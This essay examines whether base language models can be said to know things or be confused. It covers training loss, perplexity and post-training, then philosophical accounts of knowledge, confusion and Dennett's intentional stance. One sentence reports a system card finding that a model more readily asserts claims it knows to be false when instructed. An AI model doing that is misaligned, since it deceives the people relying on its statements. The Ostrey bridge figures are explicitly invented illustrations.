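# Do Language Models Know Things, and Can They Be Confused?

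## Base models and the mental words used about them

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large models of this kind. The people who build and study these models routinely describe them in mental terms, saying, for example, that a model knows Paris is the capital of France or is confused about which language to answer in. Philosophers and engineers disagree about whether such statements are true, useful as a manner of speaking, or mistaken. The question is hardest for base models, which have gone through only the first stage of training and only predict text.

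### Learning to predict text

A program first cuts the text into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or a single character such as a comma. The network then computes a score for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The probabilities are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the network again on the longer text.

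A model processes a factual question in the same steps. After the text "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", a good model gives "Charles" a high probability, and after "Charles" it gives "Darwin" a high probability.

The probabilities start out poor, and training improves them. At each position in a training document, the procedure looks up the probability that the network gave to the token that really comes next, and takes minus the logarithm of it. This number is the training loss at that position. If the next word is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, about 2.53. A probability of 1 would give a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a text of n tokens the average is

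L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(next token | earlier tokens)

and the procedure nudges the network's weights, the numbers that fix its behaviour, in whatever direction lowers L. Then it moves on to more text. Developers of the largest models repeat this over trillions of tokens.

The training loss doesn't measure truth. A falsehood repeated often enough in the training text gets as low a loss as a fact. But it is difficult to predict text well without picking up facts, since the word after "The capital of France is" depends on what the capital of France is. Most of the argument about whether a base model knows anything is about how much weight to give each of these observations.

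Researchers usually report the average loss, L, as perplexity, which is its exponential, e^L. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, the average is 1.39, and e^1.39 is 4. The perplexity is therefore 4, the same as for a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options at each token. Jurafsky and Martin give an equivalent definition, in which the probabilities are multiplied (1/64), the product is inverted (64), and the root is taken for the number of tokens (the cube root of 64 is 4). A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better, but Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing models that cut text into tokens differently, because the number of tokens enters the calculation.

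Perplexity is also a crude way to find out what a model knows, because an average over a text can't show which facts the model has learned. If the third token in the example carries a fact, perhaps a country's name, and more training raises its probability from 0.125 to 0.5, perplexity drops from 4 to about 2.5. But better predictions of the two grammatical words before it could produce the same drop.

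### From base model to assistant

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. In instruction tuning, they continue the same next-token training on requests paired with good responses. In preference alignment, people usually mark which of two responses is better, and a reward-based method pushes the model towards the preferred kind. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical manual on post-training, adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program scores the response, for instance by running a unit test on code the model has written. Verma says that the first method teaches form, the second taste and the third judgment. An assistant's facts come mostly from the base model's training, so any conclusion about knowledge in base models will apply, at least in part, to assistants.

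*How language models are trained* (2026), a teaching page by staff at the University of New Mexico, compares the base and post-trained versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B, on the same prompts. Given the line "List three causes of World War I.", the base version produced text resembling part of a homework-help website: a username, an ID number, a timestamp from November 2013, a heading for one answer, and another username. The printed output contains no causes of the war. The base version also continues a prompt that looks like a textbook chapter with more of the chapter, and a list of quiz questions with more questions. The post-trained version responds to a prompt as a request, usually with headings and bold type.

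The output doesn't show whether the base model lacks information about the causes of the war, because that line could easily appear on a forum page, and forum pages have timestamps. *Talking About Large Language Models* (Shanahan, 2022) points out that a question followed directly by its answer is not very common in ordinary text, whereas a script with named speakers is. Developers could therefore get answers out of a model by placing a short hidden script before the user's question, in which a clever AI agent has already answered two other questions correctly. The network is the same with or without the script. Researchers still use this approach when they want something particular from a base model. To get self-descriptions, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had to supply openings like "My job is to" and examine how the model continued them.

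A base model's failure to answer is weak evidence that the information is missing. The essay *taking llms seriously as language models* states the optimistic view: "Base models know a lot about the world!" On this account, they lack "handles" that would let people get the knowledge out.

### "Knows" and "confused" in working use

Researchers use these words when they are useful. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model trained on English text from before 1931, which the researchers built partly to study how models cope with things they have never met. Later text in the training data would undermine that study, and some did get in. As evidence, they report that an earlier version "clearly knew about the Roosevelt presidency". Asked who was president in 1936, it named Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws, but dated the Emergency Banking Act to 1935 instead of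 1933. They therefore applied "clearly knew" to an answer that contained a mistake but was still good enough to prove the leak.

The same team also tested for what the model lacks without asking it questions. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times and computed the model's loss on each, divided by the length of the text in bytes so that the measure doesn't depend on how the text is split into tokens. The loss rose for events after 1930, most sharply for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

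In other cases, the meaning of "know" matters more. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026), the document that reports the model's tests, Anthropic notes that the model more often goes along with instructions to "assert claims it knows to be false". Without "knows", this criticism would not distinguish lies from mistakes. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) call it "fraught" to attribute beliefs to a language model itself, as opposed to a character in the text it generates. But they later refer to "the underlying LLM, which knows that the Assistant is an AI", which shows how hard the word is to avoid.

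At the other extreme, *From Architecture to Output* (2026) uses "knows" only to count the facts a model gives with no help from the prompt. The study tested small models from two families, Pythia and Mamba. Two of the larger ones, with 2.8 billion parameters each, answered only 3 of 200 free-recall questions correctly. When the prompt contained a true statement, a smaller Mamba model repeated it in all 14 cases, but the study still lists those facts as unknown to it. That seems right, because a model can copy a statement from its prompt without knowing it.

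"Confused" covers an even wider range of meanings. Marks and colleagues recount that a Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. *The base model lens* considers the explanation that in such cases "Claude got confused and really thought it was human", but favours the influence of the base model, whose training text is full of people who wear blazers. The two explanations make different predictions. A system that really took itself for human should carry the error into other answers, such as those about its age or its lunch, whereas one that merely produced a likely phrase need not.

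In work on multilingual models, by contrast, "language confusion" is a technical term for output in the wrong language. *TLPO* (2026) defines a "non-confused word" as one whose characters all belong to the target language's character set, and scores a model by its share of such words. This score is easy to compute but a bit crude, because most English words in a French answer would pass. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) uses a stricter score, the share of responses in which every line is in the requested language. Neither measure implies anything about a state of mind.

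Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) describes "answer thrashing" during training. On one geometry problem, the model repeatedly worked out the correct area, 24, in its written reasoning but then gave the answer as 48, with growing protests in capital letters. An error in the training data had caused 48 to be rewarded. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to a conflict between a memorised wrong answer and correct working. The company doesn't call the model confused, though most people would use that word for a student who did the same.

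### Three ways to take the words

Knowing that Roosevelt was president is what philosophers call a propositional attitude, a mental state directed at a claim. Believing, doubting, hoping and fearing are others, and people can have different attitudes toward the same claim. Taken literally, the earlier sentence about Roosevelt is true only if the model is in such a state. Shanahan denies that a bare language model ever is, because at bottom it only predicts sequences. "Confused" fits the pattern less neatly, since people are confused *about* things, and often this means that their beliefs about those things don't fit together.

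The Roosevelt sentence can also be read as convenient shorthand, meaning that text from after 1930 got into the training data and is showing up in the answers. People use the same kind of shorthand when they say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. Shanahan accepts such talk as long as everyone understands it as a figure of speech, and on those terms he would let a speaker say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was. He worries that people forget it is a figure of speech when they talk about language models, which can reply. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models*, a short tutorial for users, contains a sentence that only really works as shorthand: "An AI model only knows what was in its training data". It is strictly wrong, because a model can work out a multiplication that nobody ever wrote down, but it is fine as a reminder to check recent news elsewhere.

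The remaining option is to treat the mental words as measurements of something in the model, such as the number of facts it recalls or the share of its words that are not confused. A more ambitious proposal is that "knows" measures how well the model has integrated a piece of its training text. Unlike a figure of speech, a measurement can be inaccurate. If the model gave the Roosevelt answer only for one exact wording of the question, "clearly knew" would be an overstatement, whether or not the model has a mind. Measurements also allow for degrees, which suits an answer with the right president and the wrong date.

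These readings are compatible. A person can accept the measurement, deny the mental state, and still say "knows" at work because it is short. But it is a mistake to conclude from evidence for the measurement that the model has a mind, or to dismiss the measurement after showing that the model has no mind.

It is harder to say whether a base model knows something than whether a person or an assistant does, because much of what normally supports talk of knowledge is missing. If Bob says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, Alice can ask him again tomorrow, point out a contradiction, and expect him to resolve it. She can do something similar with an assistant, since post-training gives its text a fairly steady character, or persona, that can be said to hold the belief. A base model's output has no addressee and no settled author. The same weights will continue an encyclopedia entry, a flat-earth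 pamphlet, or a story in which one character doesn't know what another is plotting, and a contradiction between two of these texts doesn't mean that anyone has changed their mind. A good prediction of the pamphlet has to be false about the shape of the Earth, so even if the base model does know that the Earth is round, no single text it produces can show it.

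## What knowing and being confused require

Whether a base model knows that the Earth is round depends partly on what knowing is. Philosophers have given several accounts of it, and a base model comes much closer to meeting some than others.

### Truth, belief and justification

On the usual starting definition, a person knows a claim if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. Because of the truth condition, philosophers call "know" a factive verb. Nobody knows that 2 + 2 = 5, however sure they are. Williamson (2000), in *A State of Mind*, gives the example of a well-informed citizen who hasn't yet heard of Lincoln's assassination. The citizen used to know that Lincoln was president but no longer does, though he has no way of noticing the difference. A language model is in much the same position once training ends, because its weights stay fixed while the world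 changes. If it knew who the president was, the next election could end that knowledge.

Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that the three conditions aren't enough for knowledge. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is justified, but it's true by luck. In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city he picked at random. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

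The same thing could happen to a model. Suppose the training text correctly names a Mr Smith as mayor of some town, and an unrelated Ms Smith has since replaced him. The model completes "The mayor's surname is" with "Smith". The answer is right and the source was good, but few people would call it knowledge. On this kind of account, a base model would need a true belief, a justification, and some non-accidental connection to the fact in order to know something.

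The justification requirement for knowledge is hard to apply to language models if justification means being able to give reasons. A base model can follow almost any claim, including that the Earth is flat, with text that looks like reasons for it.

### Reliable processes and information

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argues that a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs. The believer doesn't need to be able to give reasons for it. Perception and memory usually qualify as reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork don't. A person who learned a fact from good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence is still justified in believing it. Similarly, a base model could have justified beliefs even though it usually can't identify the page a fact came from. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*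 gives the simplest version of the matching account of knowledge, which defines knowledge as a true belief formed by a reliable process.

Goldman saw that how reliable a process is depends on how it is described. A process described narrowly enough happens only once, and is then either completely reliable or completely unreliable. "Continuing text" is an unreliable way to reach the truth, since the text might be a novel or a flat-earth pamphlet, while "completing quiz answers about capital cities" is a very reliable one. Goldman suggests using only descriptions that don't depend on subject matter. That would exclude the one about capital cities but perhaps not "completing quiz answers", so the judgment of reliability would still depend heavily on who describes the process.

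Goldman also sets a looser standard for processes that start from beliefs, such as memory. Memory can't turn a false belief into a true one, so he requires only that it generally produce true beliefs when it starts from true ones. This standard doesn't apply to next-token training, though training might well meet it, because training documents aren't the model's beliefs. Training would instead have to produce mostly true beliefs, whatever the documents contain.

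For Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, knowledge is belief caused by information. He applies this only to perceptual knowledge, such as seeing that something is blue, so using it for a system that learns from text is an extension. His definition of information is strict. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

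where k is what the receiver already knows. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is petrol left only if, given its reading, there must be some.

Dretske requires a probability of 1 partly because information could otherwise be lost in copying. Suppose 0.9 were enough. A report could make an earlier report 0.91 probable, and the earlier report could make the fact 0.91 probable, but over both links the probability can drop to about 0.83. The information would then be lost even though each link had passed it on. Much of a model's training text consists of reports of reports. Dretske softens the standard by ignoring remote possibilities, as engineers do when they assume that the spring in a voltmeter won't suddenly weaken. But hoaxes and errors in web text aren't remote possibilities, so it's doubtful that training on such text often meets even the softened standard.

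On his account, a gullible learner can know things. A man who would believe any story about elephants in the backyard still knows they are there when he sees them, because in this case the information caused the belief. So even if a base model would absorb any falsehood repeated often enough, that doesn't by itself show that it knows nothing.

Dretske holds that knowledge requires more than carrying information. Tracks in the snow carry information about animals, but the snow has no beliefs. On his account, a belief requires an internal structure that has acquired, through learning, the function of carrying a certain piece of information. Training does shape a base model's internal structures, so the dispute is over what function it gives them.

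### From knowing to believing

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) rejects as too simple the argument that models have beliefs because they know things. On this argument, a model that reliably answers that the capital of France is Paris knows it, and therefore believes it, since knowing something involves believing it. But a person can learn the meaning of a word from a dictionary, or learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. People could likewise learn about the world from a model that knows nothing. Much of the philosophy of AI and knowledge is about the people who use AI. *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (Beisbart, 2026) asks whether people are justified in relying on what AI produces, and leaves open whether an AI system could itself be a knower.

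Hofweber and colleagues also argue that base models in particular do not generally have beliefs. They grant that a model may represent the world internally, but not every representation is a belief. Someone who falsely believes they are head chef at a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. The standard for belief is truth, but the standard for a base model's internal states is how well they help to predict the training text. By that standard, a false but simple picture of the world that predicted the text well would have no defect.

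Post-training can change this. When human raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes part of what the internal states are for. Hofweber and colleagues admit that raters actually reward what they believe to be true. They also allow that a base model might have beliefs if its developers selected the training text for being true, but not if the text merely happened to be true. On this view, if two developers trained identical models on identical text, but one chose the text for its accuracy and the other for its low price, only the first model might have beliefs, even though no test of behaviour or of the network could tell the two apart. Anyone who thinks that belief depends on what a system can do will see this as a reason to reject the argument.

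Hofweber and colleagues also define a model's credence, or strength of belief, in a claim p. They put the question "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, which gives as(p), and of all the ways of saying no, which gives ds(p). Then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model asked whether p gives a probability of 0.3 to the various forms of yes, 0.1 to the various forms of no and 0.6 to everything else, its credence in p is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. Leaving out everything else matters for base models, which may well follow a question with another question. This credence can be calculated for any language model, but for a base model it needn't behave like a belief. If the training text is inconsistent enough, the credence in p and the credence in not-p can both be above 0.5. That would be irrational in a person, but Hofweber and colleagues call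 base models arational, because rational standards don't apply to them any more than to a toaster.

### Knowing without believing

If knowing requires believing and base models have no beliefs, then they know nothing. The best-known challenge to that requirement comes from the philosopher Colin Radford, who in 1966 described a student named Jean. Jean is sure that he knows no English history, but when someone quizzes him, he gets many dates right, including Queen Elizabeth's death in 1603. He feels that he is guessing. Ambardekar's *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief* adds that Jean needs prompts before he can answer. Radford thought that Jean knew the date without believing it. The philosopher David Armstrong replied that the case was too unclear to test a theory.

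Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, asked passers-by on a university campus about a version of the case. Kate has studied the date, panics in the exam, decides she'll have to guess, and writes 1603. Of the 30 people asked whether she knew the date, 87% said yes. Of another 30 asked whether she believed it, only 37% said yes. Across five such stories, 77% of answers to the knowledge question were yes, compared with 41% of answers to the belief question. These results show that philosophers can't treat it as obvious that knowledge requires belief. The results don't prove that knowledge can exist without belief.

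Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain the difference with an idea from Gilbert Ryle. Knowing something is a capacity to get it right, while believing it is a tendency to think and act as if it were true. Kate has the capacity as long as her answer comes from studying and not from a lucky guess. This account suits a base model better than the others do. The model can produce the right date because of what it learned in training, but it has no steady tendency to do so, because it will produce the wrong date just as readily when that fits the text.

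Williamson thinks it is unclear whether the examinee knows and whether she believes. He takes knowing to be a mental state in its own right, not something built out of belief. It is the most general factive mental state, so anyone who sees or remembers that it was raining knows that it was raining. On this theory, showing that a base model has a reliable true representation would not be enough to show that it knows something, because knowledge isn't a sum of such parts. The model would also have to grasp the claim. A person with no concept of chess can watch Olga playing chess, but can't see that she is playing chess. By the same standard, a model that completes "Olga is playing" with "chess" doesn't know that she is playing chess unless it has a concept of chess.

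### Being confused

Confusion in the sense of conflation means taking two things for one. In the standard example, Fred has an ant colony with two big ants but thinks there is only one, which he calls Charley. Camp (2002) argues that calling Fred confused means adopting a lenient, even paternalistic, way of judging his reasoning, rather than describing his mind. Judged this way, his claims about Charley are neither true nor false, but his arguments can still be valid. MacFarlane, in *The Logic of Confusion*, agrees that Fred's problem isn't a set of false beliefs, but argues that it can still be a fact about how his mind works, just as dyslexia is. For MacFarlane, Fred has a single mental file that takes in information from two ants. Unnsteinsson (2016), in *Confusion is corruptive belief in false identity*, disagrees with both and holds that confusion consists in implicit false beliefs about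 which things are identical. On this view, confusion also includes taking one thing for two.

On Unnsteinsson's view, a base model without beliefs can't conflate anything. On MacFarlane's, a model may be confused if one of its internal representations combines information from text about two different people. Camp's view requires no particular inner state, only a reason to assess the model's text as reasoning.

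Camp also needs a way to call arguments valid when their sentences are neither true nor false. He imagines two experts, one who takes "Charley" to mean the first ant and one who takes it to mean the second. He gives each simple sentence one of four values: yes, no, no answer, or both yes and no. MacFarlane found a flaw in this scheme. If one ant is in a tunnel and the other is on the surface, "Charley is in the tunnel" gets one yes and one no, and so does "Charley is on the surface". Both experts would reject the claim that Charley is in the tunnel and on the surface, yet Camp's rules give it the same mixed value as its parts. MacFarlane proposes keeping the experts' perspectives separate and judging the whole sentence from each.

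A model that has merged two chemists with the same name may give the birthplace of one and the prize of the other. Each answer is true of one of the chemists, so the model can get full marks on a test that grades the answers separately, even though the combined biography describes no real person. It's also unclear whom the biography is about. Radulescu (2026) describes a similar case, in which a child mistakes two teddy bears for one and calls it Bill, and he accepts that the name fails to refer even though it isn't "useless noise".

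"Confused" can also mean undecided. Someone who can't settle whether Burundi is north or south of Rwanda is confused in this sense, though they may not have conflated anything. A base model can be undecided in a minimal sense by splitting its probability between incompatible answers. But an even split may only mean that the training text is evenly split, in which case the model is predicting the text correctly, as it was trained to do.

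Psychologists also study confusion as a feeling, like the one a student has when a worked solution stops making sense. Only this sense plainly requires something that can feel. Fred is confused without feeling anything unusual, and people can be undecided while calm. Researchers can therefore investigate whether a base model is confused as Fred is, or undecided, without settling whether it is conscious.

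### Knowledge as integration

On the integration reading, "the model knows p" describes how widely the model can use its information about p across tasks where p affects the right answer, including tasks that never mention p. The information has to come from training, so copying p from the prompt doesn't count.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel say something similar. Though somewhat reluctant to use the metaphor of storage, they suggest that knowledge may require only "having the information stored somewhere and available to be deployed to guide action". But they treat consistent use of that information as a sign of belief, and think knowledge doesn't require it. The integration reading makes consistent use part of the measure of knowledge, so it doesn't separate knowledge from belief as they do.

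To illustrate the measure, suppose developers train a base model on many documents about a made-up town, Ostrey, where the Tarn Bridge has a weight limit of three tonnes. They train a control model on the same documents with the limit removed. They write each task as the opening of a suitable text, such as a quiz sheet or a driver's route plan, and sample 100 continuations from each model. The figures below are invented and show how many continuations are consistent with the three-tonne limit.

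| Task | Trained model | Control | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: what is the weight limit on the Tarn Bridge? | 96 | 4 | 92 |
| Reverse: which of Ostrey's five bridges has a three-tonne limit? | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Paraphrase: how heavy can a van be and still use the Tarn Bridge? | 90 | 5 | 85 |
| Inference: may a two-tonne van carrying 1.5 tonnes of bricks cross it? | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| Unmentioned: plan a fire engine's route to the hospital, given a street map and the engine's weight of ten tonnes | 54 | 46 | 8 |

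A simple score is the average gain over the control:

score = (1/n) × Σ (trained − control)

After subtracting the control, the average is 230/5, or 46 percentage points. Without the control, it would be 71%, which is misleadingly high because a model with no information about the limit still gets half the yes-or-no questions right and often avoids the bridge by chance.

The score depends heavily on the choice of tasks. If the developers replaced the fire engine with another paraphrase that also gained 85 points, the score would rise to about 61 with no change in the model. The separate gains are more informative than their average. In this example, the model can state the limit but hardly ever uses it when planning a route. Researchers who implant claims through further training use a related measure, belief depth, which also covers how well a claim holds up when challenged.

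### Where integration and knowledge come apart

The score would be the same if the documents were false. Suppose the Tarn Bridge were real and could carry forty tonnes. A model trained on documents that gave its limit as three tonnes would still send fire engines the long way round, and it would do so more consistently the better it had integrated the error. A model can integrate a false claim but can't know one, so a high score can at most show knowledge of claims that are also true. In this respect the reading is more like an account of belief than of knowledge.

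Justification doesn't affect the score either. The three-tonne figure might come from an engineer's survey, or from a prankster who posted a random number that happened to be right. If the documents are otherwise alike, a model trained on the survey and a model trained on the prank will behave alike. But a reliabilist would want to know where the number came from, and Dretske would deny that the prank carried any information about the bridge.

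Knowledge can also exist with little integration. Ben, another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's characters, reads an email saying that a bridge on his route to work is closed. The next morning, absorbed in his music, he drives past the turning for the detour. Two thirds of the people asked said he knows the bridge is closed. He would fail the fire-engine task, so a low score on such tasks doesn't rule out knowledge in the ordinary sense.

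A model's score also depends on whose writing it is continuing. If the text so far is a letter from a tourist who has never heard of the limit, a good continuation may send a coach over the bridge, and the tester would mark this good prediction wrong. Testers can avoid the problem by using only texts whose supposed author would know the limit, but they are then measuring what the model can supply for a well-informed character. The score doesn't settle whether the knowledge belongs to the network, to the character, or only to the tester, who may have learned the limit from the model as a hunter learns from tracks.

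On the integration reading, a model is confused about p when it has the information but hasn't connected it, or when it has pieces of information that conflict. A model is ignorant when, after training, it does no better than the control on any task. Failing to connect information is often too mild to call confusion. A model that can give the weight limit when asked about the bridge, but can't name the bridge when given the limit, seems to lack something, as Ben does, without being muddled. "Confusion" is a better word for cases where the information conflicts. If the model gives the limit as three tonnes in a quiz and thirty in a driver's handbook, and both texts have well-informed authors, then something is wrong with how it has stored the fact.

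## The theoretical case for attribution: the intentional stance

Most accounts of knowledge and belief make it hard to check whether a machine has either. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett asked when it helps to treat something as a believer, and concluded that something really has beliefs if people can predict its behaviour well by assuming it does. If he was right, a base model can have beliefs whatever its inner workings.

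### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. To predict its next move from the physical stance, an opponent would work from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, called this "pointless and herculean" because it involves far too many variables. He noted that people mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, the opponent assumes that the machine works as its designers meant it to, and works out the move from its program. From the intentional stance, the opponent treats the computer as a player who knows the rules, sees the board and wants to win, and expects it to make the best move available. Someone sitting at the board can usually use only the intentional stance.

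Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, sets out the procedure. We first assume the system is rational. We then work out what it ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Finally, we predict that it will do whatever is rational given those beliefs and desires. A thirsty animal that can see a pool should walk towards it, unless it also believes there is a predator at the water's edge. The prediction doesn't cover how fast the animal walks or which path it takes.

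Dennett added a rule of parsimony. People should use the intentional stance only where it gives them predictive power that they can't feasibly get otherwise, and they shouldn't attribute more detailed beliefs than the predictions require. They can treat a thermostat as a very simple believer that wants to keep some quantity steady. But it can't tell rooms and boilers from anything else, so at most it believes that some unspecified thing has too much of some unspecified property, rather than that the room is too hot.

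### Why Dennett denies that it is pretence

Dennett thought that statements about a chess computer's beliefs could be literally true. Shanahan uses Dennett's intentional stance but treats such statements as figures of speech.

Dennett's essay *True Believers* imagines Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. One of them competes with an Earthling to predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers the phone. Her husband is coming home early with his boss, and she asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts at once that a car will stop outside within the hour and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by tracking a vast number of physical interactions, and can't see how the Earthling did it without them. Dennett concludes that a Martian who never thinks in terms of beliefs and desires misses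 real patterns in human affairs. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he says these patterns absorb "physical perturbations and variations that might as well be considered random". For example, if one road is blocked, Mr Gardner will take another.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that data contain a pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every item. For example, a string of 1,000 binary digits might alternate between 0 and 1 except for ten errors. Listing the digits takes 1,000 bits. Stating the rule and the position of each error takes about 100 bits plus the length of the rule, since ten bits are enough to pick out one position in a thousand. The pattern is imperfect, but it would exist even if nobody noticed it. Dennett thought that we can describe behaviour concisely in the same way by attributing beliefs and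 desires. As Frankish explains, Dennett called this view mild realism. It holds that the pattern in the behaviour is real, but that the system need not contain a separate item for each belief.

Dennett also saw no principled place to draw a line between systems that really have beliefs and systems we treat as having them only because it is convenient. This is his weakest argument, because a distinction can be real without having a sharp boundary.

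The computer scientist John McCarthy reached a similar position in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). He considered it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription "expresses the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person" (quoted in Lederman and Mahowald, 2024, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*). Whether the ascription is also useful depends on whether it helps anyone understand, predict or repair the machine. An earlier version of Lederman and Mahowald's paper adds that McCarthy thought such ascriptions most useful for machines whose workings are opaque. Ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is straightforward but fairly pointless, since anyone can see how it works.

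McCarthy's condition fits the working use of "knows" well. If Alice says Bob knows that Roosevelt was president in 1936, her listeners will expect Bob to answer a question about the New Deal correctly and be able to say who beat Alf Landon. McCarthy would allow the same sentence about a language model if it supported the same expectations. This is close to the integration reading, although McCarthy was talking about mental states and the integration reading doesn't have to involve them.

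### Interpretationism

Philosophers call the general theory behind Dennett's position interpretationism:

A system believes p if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it believes p.

The intentional stance belongs to a family of views that Schwitzgebel calls superficialism, on which belief depends on outward patterns and not on inner architecture. Lederman and Mahowald say that a good explanation should be accurate, make predictions in a wide range of circumstances, and make those predictions easy to derive. Explaining an apple's fall by its desire to reach the ground is easy but has almost no predictive range, because nobody can say independently when the apple will want to fall. Explaining a friend's coffee purchase by her desire for coffee does much better, because it also predicts that she won't want another after her fourth cup and will probably want one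 tomorrow. Atomic physics would be more accurate, but nobody could use it to predict her trip to the café.

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) follows the philosopher William Child in distinguishing two versions of the theory. Pure interpretationism holds that a system has a belief if it can be interpreted as having it. Supplemented interpretationism requires some further condition as well. Dennett requires that talk of beliefs and desires explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Other philosophers could require something else, for instance that the system not simply look up its answers.

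Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the theory to language agents, programs that combine a language model with a written memory and a planning routine. One such agent, a character in a simulated town called Smallville, started with the goal of organising a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident and asked what they would like to do there. Without the goal, these conversations would have little in common. A base model is a harder case because it has no memory between texts and makes no plans to carry out over a day.

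### Balzac's wedding and the chat game

Frankish tested the intentional stance on ChatGPT 3.5. He asked where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. He then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was that day, whether the town meant anything to Balzac, and where a fan called Sally should go to see the place where her favourite author was married. The answers were all consistent with the first. Frankish thinks nobody could have predicted them without attributing to the model the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv.

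This is weaker evidence about training than it may seem. Frankish explains that the chat program feeds the whole conversation back into the model with each new question. Once the model had written "Berdychiv", later answers could draw on it, so only one answer had to come from what the model had learned in training. An interpretationist can still say that the model had the belief during the conversation. To test how well the model had integrated the fact in training, Frankish would have had to ask each question in a fresh session. In another trial, the model gave Paris as the location of the wedding.

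Beliefs alone don't produce behaviour, so an interpreter also has to say what the model wants. Frankish sees no grounds for saying that it wants to inform or advise anyone, because it has no needs that communication could meet. He compares it to the chess computer, which has no interest in passing the time or beating a rival and is most economically interpreted as wanting to play chess. Similarly, on his view, ChatGPT wants to play what he calls the chat game, in which a player receives text from an unknown source and must give replies that are cooperative by human standards, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. He concludes that language models are "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", with millions of beliefs and only one desire.

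### The test on a base model

A base model doesn't play the chat game, since it may follow a request with a forum username and a timestamp. An interpreter has to find it a different desire, and an example shows what is involved. Suppose someone wants to predict how a good base model will continue this text:

"Dr Okello flew home from Burundi to the country on its northern border, and landed in its capital,"

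Suppose a language model is given the text "The capital of the country north of Burundi is". A forecaster who takes the intentional stance reasons that the model believes Rwanda lies north of Burundi, believes Kigali is the capital of Rwanda, and wants to continue the text well. This forecaster predicts "Kigali" without counting words, and can use the same two beliefs to predict the model's quiz answers and travel plans. A forecaster who relies on counts of which words follow which in the training text will favour the capitals that people write about most, such as London. If that forecaster also counts which words appear near "Burundi", Bujumbura, Burundi's largest city, will rank higher.

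The design stance is a stronger rival to the intentional stance than word counts are. A forecaster using it reasons that developers built the model to continue text as people would, and that an informed person would write "Kigali". This prediction is as easy to make as the intentional stance's, and it uses the forecaster's own knowledge of Africa without attributing any to the model. Frankish replies that the design stance can't yield specific predictions, since nobody could use it to predict the output of a model trained on a language they don't understand. But that shows only that the forecaster has to understand the text, not that the model has beliefs about it.

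Attributing beliefs has a clearer advantage where the model's information is patchy. From the design stance, we predict that the model will write whatever an informed person would write, so we have no reason to expect it to answer questions about Rwanda well and questions about a small town's bridges badly. An interpreter who attributes some beliefs to the model and not others can keep track of these gaps. To do so, the interpreter has to test the model on many tasks, much as the integration reading requires.

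It is harder to say what desire to attribute to a base model. It can't be a desire to tell the truth. Suppose that in a comic story, a boy called Toby holds his map of Africa upside down and announces that the next country north of Burundi is. . . . A good base model should have Toby say "Tanzania", which is wrong, even if it would write "Rwanda" in a quiz. Frankish considers a desire to predict the next word but rejects it for chatbots, because the interpreter would then need to attribute enormously detailed beliefs about sequences of words. A desire between these two suits a base model better, namely to continue the document as it would really have gone on. Together with a belief about Rwanda and a belief about how muddled Toby is, this desire yields the right prediction in both cases.

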